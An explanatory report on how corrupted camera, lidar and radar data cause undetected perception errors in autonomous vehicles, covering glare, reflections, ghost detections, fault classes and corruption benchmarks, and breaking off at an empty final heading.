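# Silent failure of learned perception in autonomous vehicles when sensor data are corrupted

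## What is a silent perception failure?

Self-driving cars and cars with driver assistance sense the road through cameras, lidar (which measures distance with lasers) and radar. Trained neural networks turn the sensor data into a list of nearby objects, which the driving software uses to steer and brake. A silent perception failure occurs when this list is wrong but the system raises no alarm and the network's confidence does not drop enough to reveal the error. The list may omit a pedestrian or include a car that does not exist, while every part of the system keeps running normally.

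Many such failures begin with corrupted sensor data. Data are corrupted when a physical or electronic effect makes them differ from what a fault-free sensor would deliver in a clear scene. Examples include low sun, rain on a lens, a dead pixel and a bad cable. Deliberate attacks on sensors can produce the same symptoms, but engineers treat them as a security problem under a separate standard.

### From light to a driving decision

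*RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (Ceccarelli and Secci, 2020) divides a vehicle camera into a lens, a camera body and, inside the body, a colour filter, an image sensor and an image signal processor. The lens focuses light onto the image sensor, a silicon chip with millions of tiny receivers. Each receiver converts photons into an electrical charge, which a converter turns into a number. The receivers cannot distinguish colours, so a mosaic of red, green and blue filters (the Bayer filter) covers them, and each pixel records only one of the three colours. The image signal processor then estimates the two missing colours from neighbouring pixels, reduces noise, corrects lens distortion and outputs a finished image.

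The neural network takes in pixel values and outputs a box, a class such as "car" or "pedestrian", and a confidence score for each object it detects. Other software then locates each object relative to the vehicle and links detections across frames to track the object's identity and estimate its speed. *Simulating the Effects of Sensor Failures on Autonomous Vehicles for Safety Evaluation* (2025) describes how Autoware, an open-source driving system, uses this output. Prediction software estimates where each object will go. The planner chooses a manoeuvre and computes a trajectory, and a controller converts the trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands.

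In some autonomous vehicles, the planner works from the perception network's list of detected objects, not from the image. If a raindrop hides a cyclist and the network doesn't detect the cyclist, the planner receives the same list as it would for an empty road.

Lidar and radar feed the same list from different measurements.

- A camera measures how much red, green and blue light arrives from each direction. It captures fine detail, such as the text on a sign, but it does not measure distance, which software has to estimate from geometry.
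- A lidar sends out laser light and, in the common design, times the echo to obtain the distance to whatever reflected it. Repeated in many directions, this yields a cloud of points in three dimensions.
- A radar sends out radio waves, typically at 77 to 79 GHz, and derives the distance, speed and angle of objects from the reflections. It works in the dark and copes well with bad weather, but its picture of the scene is much coarser than a lidar's.

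Corruption can enter at any stage, and a camera still produces images after most kinds of failure. Ceccarelli and Secci listed what can break or degrade in each of the camera's five components, and whether the camera then delivers no image or an altered one. Of the 26 failures they listed, 24 can result in an altered image. The other two, a dead image processor and water ingress, always result in no image. A check for missing images would therefore catch only a minority of the kinds of failure. Ceccarelli and Secci had no data from which to rate the risks, so their list does not show how often each failure happens on the road.

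### Faults, errors, failures and insufficiencies

Automotive engineers take much of their vocabulary from ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), the International Organization for Standardization's standard on hazards that arise when a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems malfunction. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard's three central terms. A fault is an abnormal condition that can cause a component or system to fail. An error is a discrepancy between a computed, observed or measured value and the correct one. A failure is the end of an intended behaviour because a fault has taken effect. For example, a crack in a lens is a fault, and the streak it leaves across the pixel values is an error. If the camera can then no longer deliver a usable image, it has failed.

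A camera pointed at a low sun does not fit this scheme, because its image washes out although nothing in the camera is broken. ISO calls this kind of limit a functional insufficiency and covers it in a second standard, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). The standard notes that a system can behave dangerously even without the faults that ISO 26262 addresses. It lists causes including the inability to perceive the environment correctly and a lack of robustness to variations in sensor input, and describes these as particularly relevant to systems that use machine learning.

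The border between the two standards is partly a convention. ISO acknowledges that functional insufficiencies could be considered systematic faults, meaning mistakes built into the design. It keeps them separate because ISO 26262 assumes that the intended function is safe and covers deviations from it. In the low-sun case, the function works as designed, but the design is not good enough. Research papers often use the terms more loosely. Possenti and colleagues use "fault" for anything that corrupts the sensor output, including fog and glare, but note that only hardware, software and alignment problems meet ISO's strict definition.

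Whether a data link is broken or a healthy camera is facing the sun, the network receives the same kind of input, an array of numbers that differs from the one a clear scene would give. An electronic self-test may detect the broken link, but it will find nothing wrong with the camera. "Silent perception failure" covers both cases, so "failure" has a broader meaning here than in ISO 26262.

### Four cases

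At any moment the object list is either right or wrong, and the vehicle either raises an alarm or does not.

| | No alarm | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Object list right | Normal operation | False alarm |
| Object list wrong | Silent failure | Detected failure |

"Alarm" here includes any signal that the rest of the vehicle can act on, such as a warning to the driver, an error code or a clear fall in confidence. Corruption alone does not determine which row a case belongs in, because a network may well detect every car through a slightly dirty lens, which counts as normal operation.

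When Autoware detects that a lidar or camera has become unreliable, it can give that sensor less weight, switch from its neural network to a simpler method that groups nearby lidar points, or signal degraded perception so that the vehicle slows or stops. A silent failure triggers none of these responses because it goes undetected. False alarms are also a problem, because a vehicle that stops whenever its lens is a little dirty is not useful and may be a hazard to the traffic behind it.

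Some failures remain silent even when a system has a check. ISO 26262 gives the example of a system that compares two temperature sensors and treats a difference of 5 °C or more as a fault. If one cause shifts both readings by a similar amount, the difference stays below 5 °C and the system detects no fault. Similarly, a fogged windscreen could affect two cameras behind it in the same way, so comparing their images would not reveal the problem.

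### The other meaning of "silent failure"

In research on fault injection, a test method in which engineers deliberately introduce faults to see how a system responds, "silent failure" often means nearly the opposite, that a sensor stops sending data. *Simulating the Effects of Sensor Failures* uses the phrase this way. Its experiments ran Autoware in a simulated town and either cut off a sensor's data or added severe noise to them. The related term "fail-silent" describes a component designed to stop sending output when it is faulty, so that the missing output can serve as a warning.

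A sensor that stops sending data is the easier case, because data should arrive many times a second and a simple timer can detect when they don't. Autoware has a supervision layer whose tasks include detecting sensor dropouts. If a dead sensor causes errors in the object list and this layer detects the dropout, the failure belongs in the "detected failure" cell of the table.

A missing sensor is easier to detect, but it can still cause harm because the vehicle has to respond sensibly without it. In the simulations, faults in the lidar and in the gyroscope (which measures how fast the vehicle is turning) were the most serious and often led to erratic motion and collisions.

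Some faults fall between the two meanings. If a camera's software keeps repeating the last good frame, the data arrive on time and each image looks normal. A timer will not detect this fault, but a check that compares successive frames could.

### Missed, ghost and misplaced objects

An object list can be wrong in three main ways. A missed object is on the road but not in the list. A ghost object, often the mirror image of a real one, is listed but isn't on the road. A misplaced object is real but listed in the wrong position.

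Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025), in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, compared the consequences of such mistakes by inserting them directly into the data that the planning software receives. Their simulated car had to cross a one-way street through gaps between five vehicles that had right of way and drove at up to 54 km/h. They ran the scene 18,356 times, just under half of them without injected mistakes. About 1 in 100 of those baseline runs ended in a collision.

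Missed vehicles multiplied the odds of a collision by 5.2, and ghost vehicles by 2.2. The effect of misplaced vehicles depended on how they were displaced. Rotating the perceived positions by 5 to 25 degrees, as a badly aligned camera might, multiplied the odds by 2.5. Stretching or shrinking each vehicle's distance from the junction multiplied them by about 1.5, which was not statistically significant. This is weak evidence that distance errors are safe, because this condition had the fewest runs, the plausible range for the factor was 0.7 to 2.7, and the car passed closer to other vehicles.

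The multiples probably understate the effect of a lasting mistake. In half of the test conditions, the software decided at random, once at the start of each run, whether the mistake would appear, with a probability between 1% and 50%. On average, about four in five of those runs contained no mistake, but they still count towards the result. The ranking also depends on the scene. All five other vehicles were on the crossing street, so the experiment does not cover a car that brakes hard for an object that isn't there while a lorry is close behind it.

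### Average precision and the confidence score

Most evidence about the effects of corrupted sensor data consists of changes in average precision (AP), a score from 0 to 100%. AP depends on the confidence score, a number between 0 and 1 that the network assigns to each detection. Developers set a threshold, and software discards every detection that scores below it. A low threshold keeps more detections of real objects, but also more detections of objects that aren't there.

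Suppose a scene contains four cars and a network outputs five boxes. The boxes with scores of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60 each match a real car. Those with scores of 0.70 and 0.30 are ghosts, which match nothing, and no box matches the fourth car. Keeping only boxes that score above a threshold of 0.8 leaves two real cars and no ghosts, while a threshold of 0.5 leaves three real cars and one ghost.

AP combines the results for all thresholds. It is calculated by going through the boxes from the highest score to the lowest and recording, each time a new car is found, the share of boxes so far that are correct. This share is 100% at the first and second cars and 75% at the third. The car the detector missed counts as zero. AP is the mean of these four values, about 69%. Benchmarks differ in exactly how they average and in how closely a box must overlap an object to count as a match.

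Researchers can compute AP for a test set, where someone has already marked the true objects, but a car cannot compute it on the road. AP also depends only on the order of the confidence scores. If fog halved all five scores in the example, the AP would stay at 69%, but with a threshold of 0.5 the object list would be empty. A fall in AP therefore measures how much worse the detections have become, but not whether the confidence scores gave any warning.

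The confidence score is available while driving, so it is an obvious candidate for an alarm. Its reliability depends on calibration, which is how closely the scores match the share of detections that are correct. Even perfect calibration does not help when the network misses an object altogether, because a missed object has no box and therefore no score that could fall.

### With and without a human supervisor

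At Level 2 of driving automation, the car steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver must watch the road throughout. The driver therefore acts as a second perception system and may notice a failure that is silent inside the car's electronics. For example, if a camera fault causes the car's object list to omit a stationary lorry, the driver can still see the lorry through the windscreen.

A silent failure does not prompt the driver to look. When the system misses an object, there may be no sign of trouble until the car fails to slow down, and at 100 km/h the car travels 28 metres for each second the driver hesitates. People are also poor at monitoring a machine that is nearly always right. Nascimento and colleagues note that human drivers often take over late and that their vigilance declines, and ISO 21448 gives a Level 2 driver's inattention as an example of a hazard in its own right.

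In driverless operation, no one is watching the road, so the vehicle has to detect when it can no longer drive safely and bring itself to a stable stop, which engineers call a minimal risk condition. An alarm has to trigger that stop. A remote operator who joins only when the vehicle requests help does not solve this problem, because the request depends on the same alarm. A driver on board is an unreliable safeguard against a silent failure, but without a driver the car keeps using the wrong list of objects until the corruption passes, another sensor contradicts the list, or the car hits something.

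## How do reflections and other physical effects corrupt each sensor's data?

Cameras, lidars and radars locate objects from waves that reach a receiver. Their software treats each wave as if it came straight from the object, through clear air and clean optics. Glass, water, dirt and bright light break this assumption in a different way for each sensor, and faults in the electronics add more errors.

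### Glare inside the camera

In an ideal camera, the light from one distant point would land on one pixel. In a real camera, some of it scatters off the lens surfaces or bounces around inside the lens and body, and lands on other pixels. Alam, Kaleem and Kelouwani (2024), in *How to deal with glare for improved perception of Autonomous Vehicles*, describe this with a formula called the glare spread function. It gives the amount of light that lands r pixels away from the correct one:

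g(r) = p₁ · δ(r) + p₂ · exp(−p₃ · r^p₄)

The term with δ, which is zero everywhere except at r = 0, represents light that reaches the correct pixel. The exponential term represents a halo that fades with distance. The constants p₁ to p₄ depend on the camera and lens. To find them, Alam and colleagues photographed a lamp through a 2 mm hole at several exposure times and merged the images to capture both the bright centre and the faint halo.

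Every point in a scene has such a halo, but it only matters when the source is much brighter than its surroundings, like the sun or oncoming headlights. The halo can then spread across the whole image as a haze called veiling glare. Lens flare is more conspicuous and consists of distinct spots, rings or streaks that appear when light reflects back and forth between lens surfaces. Vehicle cameras are prone to both because they typically have simple lenses without anti-glare coatings, to save money and space.

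Suppose a pedestrian in dark clothing produces a pixel value of 20 and the road behind produces 40, making the road twice as bright. If veiling glare adds 200 to both, the values become 220 and 240, and the road is only 9% brighter. The pedestrian is still in the data, but much harder to make out. A shorter exposure would not restore the contrast, because it darkens both pixels by the same factor.

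Now suppose the glare adds 300, and a pixel can record at most 255. Both pixels read 255, and the pedestrian disappears from the image. This effect, called saturation, is worse than haze because software can subtract a halo of known shape but cannot recover a difference the sensor never recorded. Saturation also makes the halo harder to subtract, because the subtraction depends on the brightness of the source. Alam and colleagues therefore had to estimate the true brightness of saturated areas, such as headlights at night, before they could remove the glare around them.

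### Reflections, dirt and processing faults in camera images

A camera behind the windscreen records a faint reflection of the dashboard over its image of the road. Each surface of uncoated glass reflects about 4% of the light that hits it head-on. It reflects more at shallower angles, and light from the dashboard hits a sloping windscreen at such an angle. In strong sun, the reflection of a pale dashboard can be brighter than a shaded part of the road.

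A smooth film of water reflects only about 2% of the light that hits it from directly above, but most of the light that arrives at a very shallow angle. A camera viewing a soaked road far ahead therefore records upside-down reflections of headlights and vehicles.

Shop windows and polished vehicles produce mirror images. A flat window can show a sharp, complete image of a cyclist where there is none, while a curved car door shows a distorted one. The camera has recorded the light correctly, and nothing in the pixel values marks the cyclist as a reflection. A network can only tell from context, such as the window frame around the image.

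Dirt on the lens is too close to be in focus, so a speck shows up as a large, blurry patch. A raindrop acts as a small extra lens that smears or displaces the part of the scene behind it. Condensation blurs the whole image. Ceccarelli and Secci also list lasting damage, such as lenses cracked by gravel from other vehicles and camera bodies corroded by salty air until moisture gets into the circuits.

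The image signal processor can add errors even when the light arrives intact. If it fails to fill in the two missing colours of each pixel, the image looks pixelated. If it skips noise reduction, the image is grainy. If it skips the correction for lens distortion, straight lines bend and any position that software calculates from the image shifts.

### Missing echoes and false points in lidar

A lidar measures distance by timing a light pulse's echo and halving the distance light travels in that time. This works well on rough surfaces, which scatter light in all directions, so some of it always comes back. A mirror-like surface reflects nearly all of the light in a single direction.

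*Seeing is Deceiving* (2025), a study of deliberate attacks with mirrors, describes two possible results when a mirror deflects a lidar beam. An ordinary shop window or glass façade can produce both. If the deflected beam never returns, the lidar records empty space, even where the beam would otherwise have hit a real object. If the beam hits something else and returns by way of the same mirror, the lidar reports a point along the beam's original direction, at a distance equal to the path from sensor to mirror plus the path from mirror to object. That point is exactly where the mirror image appears to be.

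Glass is more complicated because it also lets light through. One laser pulse can produce an echo from the glass, another from an object behind it and another from the reflection of an object in front of it. In *3DRef* (Zhao and Schwertfeger, 2024), points on the surface of glass and mirrors came mostly from beams that hit nearly head-on, while false points were most common at moderate angles. A car driving alongside a glass-fronted building scans most of the glass at a slant, so it may get few echoes from the glass itself.

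Fog droplets scatter some of a lidar's laser light straight back, which creates false points close to the sensor, and they weaken the light that gets through. Possenti and colleagues model the weakening with a standard formula in which an echo from distance r keeps a fraction exp(−2σr) of its clear-air strength, where σ rises with the density of the fog and the 2 accounts for the light crossing the fog twice. They relate σ to visibility V by V = 3.912/σ. At a visibility of 200 m, σ is about 0.02 per metre, so a car's echo has 14% of its clear-air strength at 50 m and 2% at 100 m. They use the formula to grade simulated fog, not to predict how far a real lidar can see.

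Many lidars let the user choose between the strongest echo and the last one. As fog thickens, the last echo gives a picture closer to the clear-weather one, according to *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (Zhang, Carballo and colleagues, 2021). Near glass, however, using the last echo could make the data worse. Zhao and Schwertfeger found that 22% of false reflection points were second echoes, compared with about 1% of points on ordinary surfaces. Ignoring later echoes would still leave most of the false points, because 77% of them were first echoes.

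A lidar records fewer points from a wet asphalt road because water absorbs part of the laser light and a smooth film of water reflects much of the rest forwards, away from the sensor. If the reflected light hits the car in front and returns along the same path, the lidar places points below the road.

### Why road signs bloom

*Autonomous Shuttles for Last-Mile Connectivity* (2019) explains that US regulations require street signs to be retroreflective so that drivers can read them by headlight. A retroreflector sends light back towards its source from almost any angle, so a sign returns a far stronger lidar echo than anything around it. This echo makes signs easy to find but can also overload the receiver.

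*VisionSIM* (2026), which describes a simulator of robot sensors, tested a commercial lidar on a retroreflective stop sign in a laboratory. The lidar's receiver counts single photons, and each of its elements is blind for about 11 nanoseconds after a detection, which corresponds to 1.65 m of measured distance. When an echo is very strong, its earliest photons almost always trigger the element, which then misses the later ones. As a result, the measured distance is slightly wrong and the sign looks dimmer than it is.

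Blooming, the other effect, is the lidar equivalent of veiling glare. Some of the light returning from the sign scatters on the lens or bounces between the lens, the housing and the receiver, and triggers receiver elements that point away from the sign. The sign then appears to have a halo of solid points around it. *Ghosts in the Point Clouds* (2026) reports that these points can hide real objects and standard processing does not remove them. Both sets of tests used single-photon lidars, so they do not establish how severe blooming is in other designs.

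### Radar ghosts and interference

A surface acts as a mirror when its roughness is small compared with the wavelength. A 77 GHz radar has a wavelength of about 4 mm, roughly four thousand times that of a typical automotive lidar, so a plastered wall that looks matt in a camera image can reflect radar like a mirror. *The Radar Ghost Dataset* (Kraus, Scheiner and colleagues, 2021) includes mirror-like radar reflections from house and garden walls, metal containers, parked cars, a kerbstone and a guard rail. The same long wavelength lets radar work through rain and fog.

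When a radar wave bounces off a reflective surface on its way to or from an object, the radar may report a ghost, which is a detection where no object exists. Engineers call this multipath. Each bounce scatters some of the wave's energy, so signals that bounce many times are usually too weak to detect.

Ghosts of moving road users are more common in radar data than ghosts of parked cars because of how the radar filters its measurements. It sorts incoming energy by distance, angle and speed, and keeps only values that stand out from their neighbours. A walking pedestrian and the pedestrian's ghost both stand out from the stationary background by speed, so the radar keeps both.

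Multipath can sometimes help. Waves that bounce off the road can pass underneath a car and reveal another car hidden in front of it. Because these bounces are shallow, the hidden car appears almost exactly where it is.

Other radars can cause interference. Many automotive radars sweep their frequency steadily up or down and calculate distance from the difference between the frequencies they are sending and receiving. If another car's radar sweeps through the same band, its signal mixes with the echoes. This usually raises the background noise, which can hide a weak echo such as a pedestrian's. If the two sweeps are synchronized, the radar can detect an object that isn't there.

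### A worked example: a pedestrian beside a glass wall

A car's sensor is 5 m from a long glass wall. A pedestrian is on the same side of the wall, 3 m from it and 8 m further along.

The pedestrian is 5 − 3 = 2 m closer to the wall than the sensor is, and 8 m further along. By Pythagoras, the true distance from the sensor to the pedestrian is √(2² + 8²) = √68 ≈ 8.2 m.

The pedestrian's mirror image lies 3 m behind the glass. It is 5 + 3 = 8 m across and 8 m along from the sensor, so its distance is √(8² + 8²) = √128, or 11.3 m. The wave's real path by way of the glass has the same length, with 7.1 m from the sensor to the glass and another 4.2 m to the pedestrian.

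The laser pulse travels 22.6 m in all, reflecting off the glass on the way out and again on the way back. The lidar halves this distance and records a ghost point 11.3 m away in the direction it fired, which is the position of the mirror image.

A radar can produce the same ghost at 11.3 m. Because its antennas send and receive over a wide angle, it can also pick up a wave that bounces off the glass only on the way out or only on the way back. The direct leg is 8.25 m and the reflected leg is 11.31 m, for a total of 19.56 m, so this second ghost appears at half that distance, 9.8 m. Its direction depends on the return leg, because a radar takes an object's direction from the wave that arrives.

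| Path of the wave | Reported distance | Reported position |
|---|---|---|
| Direct both ways | 8.2 m | The real pedestrian |
| Out by way of the glass, back directly | 9.8 m | 1.5 m beyond the pedestrian, in front of the glass |
| Out directly, back by way of the glass | 9.8 m | 1.9 m behind the glass |
| By way of the glass both ways | 11.3 m | 3 m behind the glass |

The radars that Kraus and colleagues used can separate objects whose distances from the sensor differ by 0.15 m, so they could report one pedestrian as four. If software had the wall's position, it could discard every detection behind the wall, but the ghost in front of the glass would remain. An earlier set of labels for the same recordings used such a rule, with a lidar to find the walls, so it missed every ghost of this kind.

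The ghosts also move plausibly. If the pedestrian walks towards the glass, the mirror image walks towards it from the other side, and so towards the road. The image's speed matches its change of position, as a real person's would.

### How common are ghosts?

Zhao and Schwertfeger carried three lidars through three indoor settings and labelled every point in 48,024 scans. Between 1.7% and 29.2% of the points were false reflections.

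| Setting | Ouster lidar | Hesai lidar | Livox lidar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor with mirrors | 9.3% | 10.8% | 29.2% |
| Office rooms | 2.4% | 3.8% | 11.6% |
| Floor with tall windows and glass railings | 1.7% | 3.4% | 14.3% |

The choice of lidar mattered at least as much as the setting. The Livox's share of false points was three to nine times the Ouster's, although the two also differ in field of view and in how many echoes they report. These shares are probably far higher than on most streets, because Zhao and Schwertfeger chose places full of glass and mirrors. They note that reflective surfaces are less common outdoors, but that glass buildings can produce phantom walls that shrink the space a vehicle classifies as drivable.

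Outdoor lidar data with labelled ghosts are scarcer. *GRAR* (2026), a method for removing glass reflections, uses scans of buildings and two street scenes from stationary survey scanners, which are much denser than scans from a lidar on a moving car. *Ghost-FWL* (2026) comes closer to driving conditions, with 24,000 frames from a mobile lidar in 10 scenes. It stores the whole returning signal, not only a list of points, because methods based on geometry, such as searching for symmetrical copies, tend to fail on the sparse single frames of a moving sensor. People or software have labelled 7.5 billion peaks in these signals.

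Kraus and colleagues labelled 71 minutes of radar data, in 111 recordings from 21 scenarios. About 600,000 points belong to real objects and about 100,000 to ghosts. Ghosts make up a larger share of groups with at least three points, which are closer to what a detector would take for an object. The pedestrians and cyclists at the centre of the recordings account for about 28,000 such groups, and their ghosts for about 13,000. The three ghost paths in the worked example appeared in similar numbers.

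The radar figures do not give a rate for ordinary driving either, because Kraus and colleagues staged their scenes to collect ghosts. They parked their car beside reflective surfaces and had one person walk or cycle past. Without a measured rate, simulations have to assume one. *Analyzing Infrastructure LiDAR Placement with Realistic LiDAR Simulation Library* (2022), for example, uses a simulator set to produce a ghost for half of the beams that hit a glossy surface.

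Networks can be trained on labelled data to recognise ghosts. In *Using Machine Learning to Detect Ghost Images in Automotive Radar* (2020), a network found 56% of the labelled radar ghosts, and 53% of the points it flagged were ghosts. On the indoor lidar data, the best network's labels for false reflections overlapped with the correct ones by 89%, measured as the number of points in both sets divided by the number in either. This result is much better, but it comes from only three settings and may not carry over to a street.

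### Five classes of sensor fault

Reflections are one of many groups of effects that corrupt sensor data. Possenti and colleagues sorted the known faults of cameras, lidars and radars into five classes and wrote software that simulates them with 94 routines. Their "calibration" class, which this report calls alignment, also covers focus and colour settings. They call combined faults "synergistic".

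| Class | Examples | Usual course | Camera routines | Lidar routines | Radar routines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Dead pixel, ageing laser, failed antenna element | Permanent, sudden or slowly worsening | 15 | 8 | 3 |
| Environmental | Glare, fog, dirt, multipath | Often passing | 13 | 10 | 11 |
| Alignment | Sensor knocked out of position, drift with temperature | Permanent, gradual or sudden | 4 | 2 | 3 |
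| Software | Lost data packets, wrong time stamps, frozen driver | Intermittent, or lasting until a restart | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Combined | Cracked lens with condensation | Permanent damage with changing effects | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | | 41 | 27 | 26 |

The classes depend on the cause, so similar symptoms can fall into different classes. For example, heat that warps a radar's housing is a hardware fault, while heat that slowly shifts its angle measurements is an alignment fault. The numbers of routines reflect how many symptoms Possenti and colleagues chose to imitate, not how often each symptom occurs. Radar has few hardware routines partly because researchers have studied its hardware faults less.

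Each routine alters finished data, such as an image or a point cloud, and most have four levels of severity. A user can apply a fault to a run of consecutive frames or, for an ageing laser, make it worsen from mild to extreme. One routine delivers camera and lidar frames 0.1 to 0.8 seconds late. At 50 km/h, a car travels 11 m in 0.8 seconds, so the position of every object in the frame is well out of date even though the image is perfect.

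The software is useful for finding which faults a perception system is sensitive to, but less useful for estimating risk. Possenti and colleagues have not checked the severity levels against damaged sensors, and most routines imitate a fault's symptoms without simulating its physics. The combined faults have the weakest basis because Possenti and colleagues created them by pairing single faults rather than drawing on cases seen on the road.

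### Timing, and faults that hit several sensors

How easy a fault is to notice depends on how it develops over time. A stone that cracks a lens or a kerb strike that knocks a radar out of position causes a sudden change, which software can find by comparing the data before and after. Glare comes and goes as the car turns, and a loose connector may interrupt the data only on rough roads, so either problem may be gone by the time a mechanic looks. Gradual drift is the hardest to notice. Vibration can turn a sensor by a tiny amount each week, so the object positions measured by different sensors slowly diverge even though no two consecutive frames differ noticeably.

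Some causes affect all three sensors at once, but through different physical effects. A film of water blurs a camera image, scatters a lidar's laser light and weakens a radar's signal. Snow, ice, mud and airborne dust can also degrade all three. Fog mainly affects the camera and lidar and has little effect on radar. Errors in time stamps and alignment can affect any sensor, and they corrupt the combined data even when each sensor's own data appear normal.

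A strong lidar beam can burn permanent bright lines into a camera's image sensor, although Ceccarelli and Secci consider this very rare.

A smooth reflector can also cause consistent errors in several sensors. In the worked example, a camera would record the pedestrian's reflection in the same direction as the lidar's ghost, and the radar could report an object at the same distance. How strongly each sensor responds depends on the glass and the angle, so the sensors will not always agree. When they do, a check that accepts any object reported by two sensors will accept the ghost.

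## How much accuracy do perception networks lose on corrupted input?

Perception networks lose anywhere from almost none to almost all of their accuracy, depending on the corruption and the network. In 2020, Ceccarelli and Secci made an early and unusually broad set of measurements. After listing camera failures, they simulated them by altering images from KITTI, a public collection of street scenes from Karlsruhe labeled with the true positions of cars. They then ran six object detectors on the altered images.

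### Six detectors and 130 kinds of damage

Each of 130 settings, such as one pattern of scratches or one level of blur, was applied to every test image. Four of the detectors (FastBox, SqueezeDet, SqueezeDet+ and one built on the ResNet50 network) use a single camera and were tested on 480 images. The other two, DSGN and Disp R-CNN, use two side-by-side cameras, called a stereo pair, and were tested on 500. They compare the two views to estimate distance, so they output a three-dimensional box for each car as well as a flat box in the image. A detection counted as correct only if its box overlapped the true one by at least 70%.

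On clean images, all six detectors had an average precision (AP) of 86% to 90% for 2D bounding boxes. The table shows how corruption changed three of these scores.

| Images | FastBox | SqueezeDet+ | Disp R-CNN, 3D boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 87% | 89% | 58% |
| Dirt on the lens, average of 36 patterns | 86% | 88% | 57% |
| Scratched lens, average of 16 patterns | 83% | 87% | 56% |
| Raindrops on the lens, average of 5 patterns | 71% | 74% | 48% |
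| Raindrops on the lens, worst pattern | 38% | 41% | 27% |
| Lens flare | 60% | 57% | 45% |
| Coloured fringes, milder level | 23% | 53% | 2% |

Most dirt and scratches had little effect on accuracy, even though a person would notice them at once. Coloured fringes reduced accuracy far more. These are thin purple or green edges that appear around objects because a lens bends different colours by slightly different amounts. The camera's image processor normally removes them. When Ceccarelli and Secci simulated a processor that did not, FastBox's accuracy fell by 64 points.

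How bad an image looks to a person is a poor guide to how much accuracy a network will lose. At one level of blur, the cars were still easy to make out, but no detector scored above 60%. Ceccarelli and Secci removed the colour from images to imitate the loss of the camera's colour filter, and most of the detectors fell below 10%, although people easily find cars in black-and-white photographs. None of the six networks had trained on images with altered colours. A likely explanation for these results is that a patch of dirt leaves most of the image intact, while blur, fringes and lost colour change the patterns of edges and colours throughout it.

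A network can also detect an object but get its position wrong. With mild fringes, Disp R-CNN's AP was still 80% for 2D boxes but only 2% for 3D boxes. It found most of the cars in the image but misplaced them in space, presumably because Ceccarelli and Secci altered the images from only one of the two cameras, so the views no longer matched.

Some of these figures are less reliable than they look. Disp R-CNN's 3D score rose from 58% to 63% when a black line ran down the middle of the image. The line is unlikely to have helped, so a difference of a few points may be due to chance. Ceccarelli and Secci imitated a processor that fails to fill in each pixel's missing colours by producing images of twice the normal width and height. Four detectors scored zero on these images and a fifth crashed, at least partly because of the unusual size.

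### How corruption benchmarks work

A corruption benchmark makes tests of this kind repeatable, so researchers can compare networks. They take a labelled data set, apply each corruption at several levels of severity and run the networks without retraining them. The objects stay where they were, so the original labels remain valid. *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions* (Dong et al., 2023) uses 27 corruptions. Two later benchmarks are Robo3D, for networks that use lidar data, and RoboBEV, for camera networks that produce a map of the surroundings seen from above.

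A detector that starts with a high score has more to lose, so benchmarks often report a relative loss:

relative loss = (clean score − corrupted score) / clean score

In the flare test, SqueezeDet+'s score fell from 89% to 57%, a relative loss of 36%. FastBox's relative loss was 31%. Disp R-CNN's 3D boxes had the smallest relative loss, 22%, but also the lowest score under flare, so relative loss alone does not show how accurate a detector is on corrupted input.

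Another common method divides a network's error by that of a reference network. Under flare, FastBox scored 40 points below perfect and SqueezeDet+ scored 43 below, so FastBox's error was 93% of SqueezeDet+'s.

Benchmarks average a network's results over severity levels and corruptions. This usually gives a rare corruption the same weight as a common one, so the average is useful for ranking networks but not for estimating how often they will fail on the road.

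### Shadows and reflections that resemble lane markings

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions*, tested networks that find lane markings, which cars need for lane keeping. Their benchmark, LanEvil++, contains 14 kinds of misleading scene in four categories:

- road damage, which covers cracks, repairs, tyre marks and guard rails
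- traffic obstruction, in which pedestrians, vehicles or bicycles hide the markings
- shadows of streetlights, fences, railings and wires
- reflections of sunlight, of streetlights and from vehicles

Most of these are not corruption in the strict sense, because a camera that records the shadow of a railing has recorded the scene correctly. Reflections come closer to corruption. In the sunlight scenes, the car drives towards the sun and glare washes out white and dashed lines. A wet road makes the glare worse. In the streetlight scenes, which are set at night, the reflections of white and yellow lamps match the usual colours of lane markings. In the vehicle scenes, light reflected from bodywork can hide the vehicle ahead.

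Zhang and colleagues built 94 scenes in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and gave each illusion five levels of severity. They trained seven lane-detection networks on 40,000 clean simulated images, then tested them on 36,041 images with an illusion and 14,251 matching images without one.

The researchers used two scores, accuracy and F1. Accuracy is the share of points along the true lane lines that the network places within 20 pixels of the right position. F1 is stricter, because a predicted lane counts only if more than 85% of its points are correct. It also penalises missed lanes and predicted lanes that don't exist. The losses below are in percentage points, averaged over the seven networks.

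| Category | Loss in accuracy | Loss in F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Road damage | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| Traffic obstruction | 3.0 | 7.2 |
| Shadow | 7.2 | 12.8 |
| Reflection | 6.9 | 13.4 |
| Overall | 5.3 | 10.5 |

Shadows reduced accuracy the most, and Zhang and colleagues call them the most disruptive category, but reflections were slightly worse by the stricter F1 score. They average the three kinds of reflection together, so it is unclear whether the sun, streetlights or other vehicles caused the most trouble.

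The losses also grew with severity, which the averages don't show. At the mildest level, the networks lost 2.5 points of accuracy and 6.9 points of F1. At the most severe level, they lost 19.1 points of accuracy and 33.9 points of F1. The overall averages are much closer to the mild end, so they are a poor guide to performance when driving into a low sun on a wet road. In a smaller test with one network, GANet, accuracy fell by 8.9 points with two illusions at once, compared with 7.5 points with one.

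GANet was a better choice than SCNN, even though it lost the most accuracy of any network (7.5 points) and SCNN lost the least (4.1 points). GANet still scored 80.6% with illusions present, well above SCNN's 69.4% on clean images.

Zhang and colleagues also tested four vision-language models, which answer written questions about a video clip. ChatGPT rated each answer against a reference answer. Illusions lowered these ratings by 2.0 points on average, and shadows by 0.6. These results don't show that the models are more robust than lane detectors, because an answer can be acceptable but too vague to steer by.

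### From a few points of accuracy to a crash

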